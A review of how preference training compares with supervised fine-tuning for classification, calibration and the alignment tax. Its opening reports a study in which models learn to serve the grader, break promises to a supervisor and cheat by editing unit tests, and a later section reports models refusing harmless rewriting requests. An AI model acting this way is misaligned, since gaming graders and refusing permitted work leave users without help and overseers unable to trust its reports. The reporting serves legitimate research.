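A model can become long-winded or sycophantic without representing that it is being scored. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a different possibility, reward-seeking, in which a model learns to infer what its grader rewards and does that instead of what its users or developers want.

A model that seeks the grader's approval is hard to distinguish from one that tries to do what developers want, because a good grader rewards what developers want. To separate the two motives, the researchers changed what the model believes. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership want opposite things. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on a set with the two preferences swapped. Any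 difference in the copies' behavior would show whose wishes influence the model more.

They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish a coding task without that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

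| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The same trend appeared for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's preferences influenced the model more as training went on, while the relative influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. By late in training, the model was therefore not just more responsive to authority in general.

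Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with rewards for passing unit tests and that had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 before that training, and 15 points in Kimi K2.5, up from 2.

These results concern reinforcement learning in general more than human feedback. The grader in the documents was an automatic code checker, and the comparison involved no human labellers. The researchers' explanation is that working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every training environment, so more reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to develop this strategy. Their definition of a grader includes a reward model trained on people's choices, and the same incentive could exist in RLHF, but they didn't test it. RLHF with a single reward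 model may encourage this strategy less, because fixed habits such as writing more can raise the score on most prompts.

Better labels can reduce flattery by giving flattering answers lower scores. They may do little about reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets a high score however good the grader is. The evidence for the upward trend comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Fine-tuning on the fictional documents may also have changed the models in other ways.

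## Does classification need preference training as open-ended writing does?

A classification task usually has one right answer for each text, while a request for a story or advice has many good ones. This suggests that preference training should matter much less for classification than for open-ended writing.

### What a comparison adds to an answer

Suppose a model has to label a product review as positive, negative or neutral. A demonstration that pairs the review with "positive" implies that "positive" is better than both other labels. A comparison that prefers "positive" to "negative" gives only half of that information, because it doesn't rule out "neutral". With K labels, one demonstration gives as much information as K − 1 comparisons.

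If the task is to write a bedtime story about a bear, a demonstration supplies one good story but doesn't show whether a shorter or funnier one would have been better. Comparisons that rank the model's own stories can provide this information.

The argument assumes that all wrong labels are equally bad. If one wrong diagnosis is more dangerous than another, a comparison between the two could record that. But researchers who apply preference training to classification usually pair the correct label with a wrong one, which adds no information beyond the correct label. Disagreement between labellers doesn't weaken the argument, because SFT can use all of their labels. If seven out of ten people call a post dangerous, SFT on all ten labels teaches the model to give "dangerous" a probability of 0.7.

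### What InstructGPT's customers wanted

Classification and question answering together made up about 18% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues categorized, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

Public research datasets had a very different mix of tasks, because researchers favored tasks that a program can grade. FLAN and T0 are two collections that turn such datasets into instructions. OpenAI fine-tuned its 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on each collection. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say this is because the collections contain too little open-ended writing and their inputs are less varied than real requests.

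The training prompts also differed, so these win rates don't isolate the effect of preference training. Against OpenAI's SFT model, the FLAN model won about 30% of comparisons, the T0 model about 27%, and InstructGPT 73%. Much of InstructGPT's lead over FLAN and T0 therefore came from better-matched demonstrations. All the test prompts came from customers, so the comparison provides very little evidence about which model was the best classifier.

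### DPO with two labels

With two labels, DPO can be exactly the same as SFT. Suppose the model gives the correct label probability p and the wrong label 1 − p. The SFT loss, usually called cross-entropy in classification, is −ln p.

DPO's loss depends on how much training has raised the correct label relative to the wrong one, compared with the reference model. If the reference model is undecided and gives each label 0.5, this gap is

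ln(p/0.5) − ln((1 − p)/0.5) = ln( p/(1 − p) )

With β = 1, the DPO loss is −ln σ(gap). Here the gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), and σ(ln(p/(1 − p))) = p, so the loss is −ln p, the same as cross-entropy.

The reference model is usually the SFT model, which already favors one label. When DPO begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the gap is zero for every example. DPO therefore starts by pushing equally hard on examples the model gets right and examples it gets wrong, whereas further SFT would concentrate on the wrong ones. The table shows how hard each method pushes up the correct label's score relative to the wrong one's.

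| Probability of correct label after SFT | More SFT | DPO at the start, β = 1 | DPO at the start, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

SFT and DPO also lead to different probabilities. Suppose 80% of labellers call a certain kind of message urgent, and after SFT the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. DPO on the same labels with β = 1 multiplies the odds by 4, to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. With β = 0.1 it multiplies them by 4¹⁰, about a million, so the model becomes almost certain. In effect, DPO counts evidence that SFT has already used. The most probable label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the probability no longer matches the share of labellers who chose that label.

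DPO can still correct mistakes. If SFT had left the probability of "urgent" at only 0.3 in this example, DPO with β = 1 would have raised it to 0.63 and changed the model's answer. But more SFT would have raised it further, to 0.8.

In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a small medical model with 100 million parameters. They trained it to answer multiple-choice questions, first with SFT and then with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. DPO sharply widened the gap in log probability between correct and incorrect answers but changed accuracy little. They conclude that at this size DPO refines distinctions the model can already make and doesn't add knowledge.

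DPO matches SFT exactly only when the two labels share all the probability. They do in a classifier with a linear layer, but a model that writes its label as text can also move probability to other words. DPO can then make both labels less likely, as it did in the one-token experiments by Razin and colleagues. With three or more labels, each preference pair includes only one wrong label, so a single DPO update may leave the other wrong labels almost as likely as before.

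### When checking is easier than writing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why RLHF often beats DPO on a fixed dataset when both learn from the same comparisons. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training data, and sampling new responses adds no human judgements. The researchers proved that the two approaches give the same result under ideal conditions, with reward models and policies that can represent the same things.

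In real training runs on summarising Reddit posts, online DPO had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO, regardless of how much of the preference data was used. Both versions used the DPO loss, so the choice of algorithm couldn't explain the difference. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post and a reward model ranked them.

The proposed explanation is a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging an answer can be easier than producing one. Most people can tell a good summary from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one. If the same is true of models, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning can then find responses that satisfy it. DPO has to use the same data to directly learn the harder skill of writing good responses. One result supports this explanation: a reward model much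 smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

The gap in difficulty between learning a reward model and learning a policy should disappear for one-token answers, because each would give every label a score. In a 100-token response, the reward model scores only the finished text, but the policy has to learn which first words lead to good endings.

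Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction with two-word summaries. GPT-4o wrote the pairs, chose between them and judged the results. Online training improved the win rate by only about 1 point.

Two-word summaries still differ from classification labels because there are millions of possible ones. The result could also be explained by short summaries being easier to cover with a fixed set of pairs, so that new samples would add less even if judging were still easier than writing.

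Another of their tests kept the summaries at full length but changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one human-written reference summary. A reward model could score this perfectly only if it had learned the reference, and a model that had learned the reference could write it. Online training again brought no improvement, although a second pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly. The advantage of online training therefore disappeared both when outputs were short and when each post had, in effect, a single right answer.

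Both tests compared two kinds of preference training, so they support the view that a separate reward model and new samples add little for classification. They don't show whether DPO improves on SFT.

### Fine-tuning experiments with labels

*Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine by Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with SFT followed by DPO on several medical tasks, using Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both already instruction-tuned. Each cell shows the score before fine-tuning, after SFT and after DPO.

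| Task | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection or not (F1) | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Message urgent or not (F1) | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Message for a physician or a medical assistant (F1) | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52 or 0.58 → 0.66 |
| Open-ended exam questions (accuracy) | 7% → 28% → 36% | 22% → 33% → 40% |
| Summaries of hospital notes (rating, 1 to 5) | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |

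The first task has a clear rule. A patient counts as having an infection if the text describes both white blood cells in the urine and symptoms such as pain when urinating. With 300 training examples, SFT brought both models close to a perfect score. This left DPO little room to improve them, and it made no significant difference.

An earlier version of the study, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), included another classification task that the journal article leaves out. The models had to choose between three causes of low blood sodium using three laboratory values. Llama scored 0.18 both before fine-tuning and after SFT, and 0.27 after DPO, while Mistral stayed at about 0.16. The difference between SFT and DPO was not significant for either model. If these scores are averages over the three causes, a model that always gave the same answer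 would get 0.17. So SFT isn't always enough for a task with a clear rule, and here DPO didn't reliably fix the problem.

In a harder test, Mahajan and Rangaswamy (2025), in *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to sort social media posts from India into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech, categories on which people often disagree. SFT on 3,156 posts raised macro-F1 from 34.4 to 69.5. They then ran DPO on 790 more posts, pairing each correct label with the wrong label to which the SFT model gave the highest probability. Macro-F1 fell slightly, to 68.4.

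With 987 test posts, DPO's drop of about one point could easily be chance. But DPO didn't help even though it used new labelled data and rejected labels chosen to match the model's most likely mistakes. In the same study, SFT worked better with the label alone than with a written justification and a label, probably because the label contributed little to the loss when a justification was included.

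Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The model had a linear layer for the two labels. Accuracy was 89.87% after SFT alone, 90.05% after SFT and DPO, and 89.46% after DPO alone.

The paper's DPO formula leaves out the reference model. With two labels, the formula then becomes ordinary cross-entropy at a different temperature, which would explain why DPO worked nearly as well without SFT. Each figure is the best result from a single run on the same development data that the researchers used to choose the checkpoint, so a difference of 0.18 points means little. The amount of training data mattered far more. In a separate comparison, increasing it from 28,300 to 283,000 examples raised accuracy from 83.9%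 to 88.7%.

Feng and Yang also had the model continue Shakespeare's sonnets, where DPO raised the score by at most 0.28 points on a 100-point scale. This is weak evidence against the idea that open-ended writing benefits more from preference training, because there were at most 325 preference pairs and the score measured overlap with Shakespeare's own lines. A good continuation in different words would have scored badly.

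*Anxiety and depression.* *From Baselines to Preferences* (Arcan, 2026) compared preference methods on sorting transcripts of clinical-style interviews into four classes based on signs of anxiety and depression. The choice of method made a large difference. The table shows the best run for each method.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 with rebalanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.352 | – |
| SFT | 0.340 | – |
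| DPO | 0.247 | 0.349 |
| ORPO | 0.318 | 0.380 |
| KTO | 0.120 | 0.120 |

KTO's scores exactly match those of a model that always chooses a class making up 32% of the test set. Its recall averaged over the four classes is 0.25, which means it correctly identified every example of one class and none from the other three. ORPO came closest to SFT, perhaps because ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss.

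Rebalancing the classes in the training data helped both DPO and ORPO, and ORPO then had the best score in the study. Arcan didn't try rebalancing with SFT, so this doesn't show that ORPO is better than SFT. SFT also scored higher than rebalanced ORPO, 0.645 to 0.597, when each class counted in proportion to its size. ORPO's lead came from the best of four runs, and its average macro-F1 was 0.329, about the same as the 0.324 average for the most consistent SFT setup.

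### Why triage gained from DPO

The triage results of Savage and colleagues are the main evidence against the single-answer argument. Triage is a classification task with two labels for urgency and two for who should reply, yet DPO improved three of the four scores.

Triage differs in that its criteria are hard to state. The model has to learn from examples where one physician draws the line between a message that needs a doctor and one that a medical assistant can answer. Another physician might draw it elsewhere, so these labels are closer to preferences than to facts. Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple associations between words and labels, while DPO's negative examples help the model recognize more complex patterns.

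But the negative examples contained no extra information, because when there are only two labels, rejecting "medical assistant" is the same as choosing "physician". The extreme speech study is also a problem for this explanation, since its categories are at least as subjective and DPO didn't help there.

The two studies differ in how much the models had learned before DPO. SFT doubled the score for extreme speech. In triage, it changed Llama's scores by only 0.03 and −0.02, neither significantly, so Llama still hadn't learned most of the physician's rule. DPO then used the same examples again and took two to four times as much computing time as SFT. Its gain may simply come from a second, more effective round of training on the labels. Mistral's urgency score, which DPO didn't improve, was already high before any fine-tuning.

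The study did not include a longer SFT run, which would have tested this. Savage and colleagues did try several learning rates, and they stopped each run when validation error levelled off. This rule is reasonable, but for both InstructGPT and LIMA, held-out loss was a poor guide to when to stop training.

The size of one gain is also uncertain. The article's abstract gives Mistral's score for choosing the right person to reply as 0.52 after SFT, but the main text and the 2024 version give 0.58. DPO raised the score to 0.66, a gain of either 0.14 or 0.08. One physician labelled all the messages, and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones, where unstated criteria matter most.

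The exam questions fit the argument more easily. Each had one correct answer, but the models had to write it without seeing any options, so they could make many different mistakes. The rejected answer was a wrong option from the original multiple-choice exam, which is usually a tempting mistake. A demonstration of the correct diagnosis doesn't show the model which mistakes to avoid. For the summaries, GPT-4 both wrote the preferred examples and graded the results, so DPO may have taught the models GPT-4's style as much as how to summarise better.

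The open models these studies fine-tuned had at most about 8 billion parameters, except for one 70-billion-parameter model that Mahajan and Rangaswamy trained only with SFT. A larger model might learn an unstated rule from SFT alone, but none of the studies tested this.

### Reinforcement learning with correct labels

Somayajula, Hu and colleagues (2025) report an apparently clear counterexample in *Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on GLUE, a set of language tests that includes judging sentiment, grammar and whether one sentence follows from another. The average score was 78.5 with SFT and 84.8 with PPO.

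This PPO training used no human preferences. On the classification tasks, the reward was 1 for the correct label, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. The reward came from the same labels that SFT used, so the result is about how to train on correct answers rather than the value of preference comparisons.

The SFT baseline also looks too weak. On SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the SFT model scored 96.4 on the validation data but only 73.8 on the test data, while PPO scored about 96 on both. A drop of more than 20 points on such similar data suggests that something went wrong with the SFT model's test answers. If the SFT model had scored 96.4 on the test data too, PPO's average test lead would have been 3.8 points instead of 6.3. On the validation data for the same tasks, the lead was only 2.2 points (86.3 against 84.1). BERT-base,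 which has about a sixtieth as many parameters, also had a higher test average than the SFT model, at 79.6.

Random sampling may explain part of PPO's remaining lead over SFT. Somayajula and colleagues sampled one answer per example, at a temperature of 1. Suppose that 80% of texts of a certain kind are positive and the model can't distinguish them from the rest. SFT trains the model to give "positive" a probability of 0.8, so a sampled answer is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. PPO rewards correct answers, so the model learns to answer "positive" every time and is right 80% of the time. If both models always gave their most probable label, both would be right 80% of the time.

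PPO had a more genuine advantage on STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are from 0 to 5. The PPO model scored 92.6 and the SFT model 84.7. PPO's reward depended on how close the rating was to the correct one, whereas cross-entropy treats an answer of 3 as no better than 0 when the correct rating is 4. The single-answer argument doesn't fully apply here because some wrong answers are better than others.

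PPO also preserved the model's other abilities better than SFT did. After training on film reviews, the models were tested on rating Amazon reviews from 1 to 5. The PPO model was right 39% of the time, compared with 27% for the original chat model and less than 1% for the SFT model, which often failed to use the required format. This difference matters if the model will also be used for other work, but not if it will only assign the labels it was trained on.

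The same study gives indirect evidence on whether earlier preference training helps. The researchers ran PPO on both Llama 2 Chat, which had already been through SFT and RLHF, and its base model. On the validation data, the chat version averaged 85.1 and the base version 82.5. The difference was large on some tasks, but the base version was slightly ahead on SST-2. The comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of learning to follow instructions during SFT.

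Somayajula and colleagues came closest to testing preference-based rewards when they replaced the exact check with a learned reward model. Llama wrote four responses to each of 5,000 film reviews, each containing a sentiment label and a short analysis. GPT-4o ranked the responses, always placing correct labels above wrong ones, and a small BERT model learned to predict the rankings. PPO with this reward model improved the analyses, which GPT-4o rated 4.1 out of 5 instead of 3.5, but label accuracy fell from 96.4% to 89.7%. The researchers suspect that the reward model had too little training data and that the policy exploited its errors. An exact check of the label avoids this problem but doesn't measure the quality of the analysis.

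## How well does an aligned assistant work as a classifier?

Many people who need a classifier don't fine-tune one, but instead describe the labels to a preference-trained assistant and ask it to pick one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar method, in which GPT-4 classifiers read a response alongside a written rubric and labelled the response as, for example, a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or disallowed content. The labels then helped set the reward for training GPT-4.

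### What instruction tuning adds

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on two simple classification tasks. SST involves judging whether a snippet of a film review is positive or negative, and RTE involves judging whether a statement follows from a passage. A program compared the probabilities of the permitted labels, so even GPT-3 always gave a valid answer. The table shows accuracy.

| Task, model size and prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
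|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1.3B, no examples | 59.2% | 87.3% | 81.2% |
| SST, 6B, no examples | 61.6% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| SST, 175B, no examples | 89.8% | 90.7% | 90.0% |
| SST, 175B, 15 examples | 94.4% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| RTE, 175B, no examples | 56.3% | 57.0% | 66.8% |
| RTE, 175B, 15 examples | 61.4% | 70.0% | 76.5% |

SFT raised the smaller models' accuracy on SST from not much better than guessing to almost 90%. But the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 reached 93.0% when its prompt included 15 labelled examples, so it could already do the task. Instruction tuning mostly removed the need for examples. Reinforcement learning did not consistently improve SST scores. It seems to have helped on RTE, but that test has only 277 questions, so each score has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points.

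### Less reliable probabilities

Users often need a probability as well as a label, for example to decide which texts a person should check. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 answers right at 95% confidence and 60 of another 100 right at 60% confidence, the gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the error is 0.075.

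Post-training made the probabilities GPT-4 assigns to its answers less reliable, raising its calibration error on part of MMLU from 0.007 to 0.074. The base and RLHF versions still did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found the same problem in six newer open models (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026). They also ran each instruction-tuned model without its chat template, to separate the effect of the training from the effect of the chat format.

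| Model | MMLU accuracy, base → tuned with template | Error, base | Error, tuned, no template | Error, tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
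| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Most of the rise comes from the training. In each family, the larger tuned model is better calibrated than the smaller one. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports a similar contrast between two released OpenAI models. When GPT-4 gave an exam answer a probability of about 0.96, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5.

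Post-training also makes mistakes harder to spot, because more of them come with high confidence. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), base models made high-confidence errors on at most 0.5% of 22,267 factual questions. After post-training, errors were concentrated at probabilities of 0.95 or more, and Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error rose from 0.018 to 0.262.

One likely cause is the loss. Cross-entropy, which pretraining and SFT use, is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. DPO's loss lacks this property and can push a probability well past the share of people who chose that label. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. Reward models may also contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues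 cite work showing that these models often score confident responses higher, whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also identifies benchmarks as a cause, because most of them give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer and so reward guessing.

SFT can also make a model too certain. Ouyang and colleagues measured bias using pairs of sentences. When the prompt didn't tell the models how to behave, the average entropy on one dataset was 0.41 bits for GPT-3, 0.24 for the SFT model, 0.33 after PPO and 0.41 for InstructGPT, whose training mixed in pretraining text. An entropy of 0.41 bits corresponds to a split of about 92 to 8 between the two sentences, and 0.24 bits to about 96 to 4. The SFT model was the most certain, perhaps because it had trained on its demonstrations for 16 epochs. When the prompt asked for a respectful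 answer, InstructGPT's entropy also fell to 0.24, and it seemed more certain whether or not it favored the stereotyped sentence. An assistant's certainty is therefore weak evidence of either prejudice or knowledge.

### Asking for confidence in words

Companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal its token probabilities, so users ask it to state its confidence instead. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which this worked better than token probabilities for instruction-tuned models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got less encouraging results when they asked models how likely each of the four options was to be right, one option at a time. The average error of the stated percentages was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for tuned models using the chat template. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that said "86%" every time would also have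 an error of 0.61. The difference between the two studies may come from their tests, since most of the options Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about were wrong answers that the model might never have chosen.

The model's stated confidence was more accurate when the prompt presented the answer as the user's suggestion instead of the model's own. The average error fell by 0.18 for confidence stated as a percentage and by 0.26 for confidence expressed in phrases such as "somewhat high". Someone labelling texts could therefore get a label from the model first, then open a new conversation, propose that label as their own and ask how likely it is to be right.

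### When a threshold fails

Suppose a clinic uses an assistant to flag urgent messages, and missing an urgent one is four times as bad as a false alarm. The clinic should flag every message that has more than a 20% chance of being urgent. At exactly 20%, flagging and not flagging carry the same expected harm, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

Now suppose post-training has multiplied the model's log odds by 5, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1.

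| True chance that a message is urgent | Probability the model gives |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0000004 |
| 20% | 0.001 |
| 30% | 0.014 |
| 43% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.986 |

If the clinic keeps its threshold at 0.2, it will flag only messages with at least a 43% chance of being urgent. Given 100 messages that each have a 30% chance, it will flag none and miss about 30 urgent ones, which is as bad as 120 false alarms. Flagging them all would cause only about 70 false alarms. An accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the most probable label is the same as before.

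In this example, the clinic can easily correct the problem by lowering its threshold to 0.001 or dividing the log odds by 5. Dividing the log odds is called temperature scaling, and it uses labelled examples to find the divisor, or temperature, that makes the probabilities fit best. But if the model outputs only whole percentages, messages with a 5% and a 20% chance will both come out as "0%", and no correction can separate them.

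Temperature scaling also fails when a model is confidently wrong most of the time, because it can't move a probability from one side of 0.5 to the other. Platt scaling can, because it adds a constant to the log odds as well as rescaling them. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested both on the confidence that GPT-5-mini stated when rating texts. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

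| Dataset and measure | Original | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humor in headlines, calibration error | 0.329 | 0.136 | 0.031 |
| Humor in headlines, Brier score | 0.337 | 0.251 | 0.235 |
| Emotional dominance, calibration error | 0.624 | 0.351 | 0.005 |
| Emotional dominance, Brier score | 0.527 | 0.251 | 0.130 |

Platt scaling makes the model's confidence accurate on average, but the Brier scores suggest that the corrected confidence gives users almost no help in deciding which ratings to check. A constant confidence of 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, so temperature scaling seems to have moved nearly every confidence value to 50%. For emotional dominance, the calibration error of 0.351 left after temperature scaling then implies that about 15% of the ratings were right. A constant confidence of 15% would give a Brier score of about 0.13, which is what Platt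 scaling achieved.

Further training can improve calibration more than temperature scaling does. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned aligned models on multiple-choice questions with known answers. One model's calibration error was 0.195 after DPO, 0.113 with temperature scaling and 0.024 with their method. They warn that a model fine-tuned too far in pursuit of accuracy cannot stay well calibrated. Their method also needs labelled data, which people who prompt an assistant usually hope to avoid.

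### The alignment tax

Preference training can also make a model worse at the task itself. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) calls this loss the alignment tax and defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards.

Ouyang and colleagues measured the alignment tax on reading comprehension (SQuADv2), questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage (DROP), choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) and translation from French. Each cell gives the scores of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the model trained with plain PPO and the model whose training also included pretraining text (PPO-ptx), in that order.

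| Task | No examples in prompt | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.3 → 43.7 → 59.9 | 69.8 → 52.0 → 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 → 13.1 → 15.2 | 35.3 → 27.8 → 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 78.1 → 74.3 → 80.7 | 79.1 → 75.9 → 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 → 24.2 → 34.3 | 39.9 → 26.6 → 36.8 |
| SST (accuracy) | 89.8 → 92.0 → 90.0 | 94.4 → 94.4 → 93.8 |

The pretraining text more than reversed the performance loss on HellaSwag and recovered about three quarters of the loss on translation. On DROP, it recovered about three quarters with examples in the prompt but only 15% without them. Performance on sentiment classification had not fallen.

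Part of the drop in scores on reading questions may come from the style of the answers, because F1 here measures word overlap with a short reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44" and the model writes "people aged 25 to 44", the answer is correct but scores only 0.75.

A stronger KL penalty didn't work as a substitute. Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. SQuADv2 and DROP scores still didn't fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. The penalty applies only to customers' prompts, which rarely require the skills those two benchmarks test.

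In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues found that benchmark scores dropped severely only in small models. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, when the prompt contained no examples. With examples, average scores stayed about the same. They didn't report SQuADv2, DROP or translation, but both studies tested HellaSwag, where plain reinforcement learning raised scores in their larger models and lowered them in OpenAI's. Size can't explain this difference, because OpenAI's model was larger. Training on demonstrations might explain it, because OpenAI's SFT model also did worse than GPT-3 on HellaSwag (74.1 with examples), and Bai and colleagues didn't train on demonstrations.

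Recent work suggests that the alignment tax depends on how closely a task resembles the preference data. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained with SFT to handle questions about company filings. One of its tasks was to classify the user's query by replying with one of five labels. Yuan then applied DPO with 647 preference pairs, none of which involved these labels. About 70% of the pairs favored a long, detailed analysis over a shorter, vaguer one.

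Label accuracy fell by an average of 30 points over eight runs. Scores fell by only 0.6 points for extracting a company's ticker symbol, section and date from a passage, and by 3.5 points for writing structured commands. The training loss included an SFT term meant to preserve the chosen responses, but it didn't prevent the drop in label accuracy. Invalid labels were mainly a temporary problem during training, while wrong labels kept becoming more common.

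Yuan also shows how easily a scoring rule can make accuracy appear to fall. Partway through training, extraction accuracy appeared to drop to 61.6%, but it was 98.8% once the scoring program accepted "1" and "Item 1" as the same section. The study covers one small model, three tasks and artificial preferences, so a 30-point loss may be unusual, but it is a reason to test label accuracy after preference training that rewards long answers.

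### Refusals and skewed labels

An assistant can also refuse the task. OpenAI acknowledged that after RLHF its models sometimes refused innocuous requests. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts in inoffensive language. On two datasets, the models refused 2.7% to 20.1% of the time. On a third, whose posts name many more social groups, the highest refusal rate was 32.5%. The paper suggests that group names lead models to overestimate the harm. Refusals may be rarer for labelling, since the model doesn't have to rewrite the post.

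Even a moderate refusal rate can distort a study. Suppose 300 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and an assistant refuses to label 20% of those and 2% of the rest. If it labels the remaining 926 posts correctly, it will mark 240 as hateful. A researcher who drops the refusals will report that 26% of posts are hateful instead of 30%.

Counting refusals is also error-prone. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge in 26 models, used a small language model to detect them. A later check found that 36.5% of the 218,901 apparent refusals were probably not refusals, although the main effect of safety training remained after correction. Neither study covers medical or political annotation, where refusal rates could be quite different.

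An aligned assistant may classify some categories less well than others. In the extreme speech study by Mahajan and Rangaswamy, GPT-4o without fine-tuning had an F1 of 71.5 for derogatory speech, 48.6 for dangerous speech and 36.6 for exclusionary speech. Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.0, 14.2 and 26.1. This would happen if the models used "derogatory" as a default, but F1 alone can't confirm that they did, and without base models for comparison we can't tell whether preference training was responsible. Sycophancy could also skew the results, since a prompt that reveals what the researcher hopes to find could influence both the labels and the stated confidence.

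### Assistants against small fine-tuned models

With a few thousand labelled examples, a much smaller model can beat a prompted assistant. On extreme speech, GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 52.2, while a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 65.6. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 48.7 to 71.7. Arcan cites a comparison on mental-health text in which fine-tuning also predicted better than prompting.

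On easier tasks the accuracy gap is smaller, and cost matters more. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned BERT-family encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on film reviews, news topics and encyclopedia categories. The encoders were about as accurate or better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. They were trained on 25,000 to 560,000 examples per task, far more than most projects can afford to label. Newer assistants may be more accurate, but a large model that writes its answer token by token will still usually cost more to run than a small encoder.

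An encoder's owner can also keep the same version for years, whereas a provider may change an assistant without notice. The owner can see the encoder's probabilities too, and these tend to be useful. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) found that BERT and RoBERTa, a later encoder of the same type, were well calibrated on texts like their training data, and that temperature scaling improved their calibration further.

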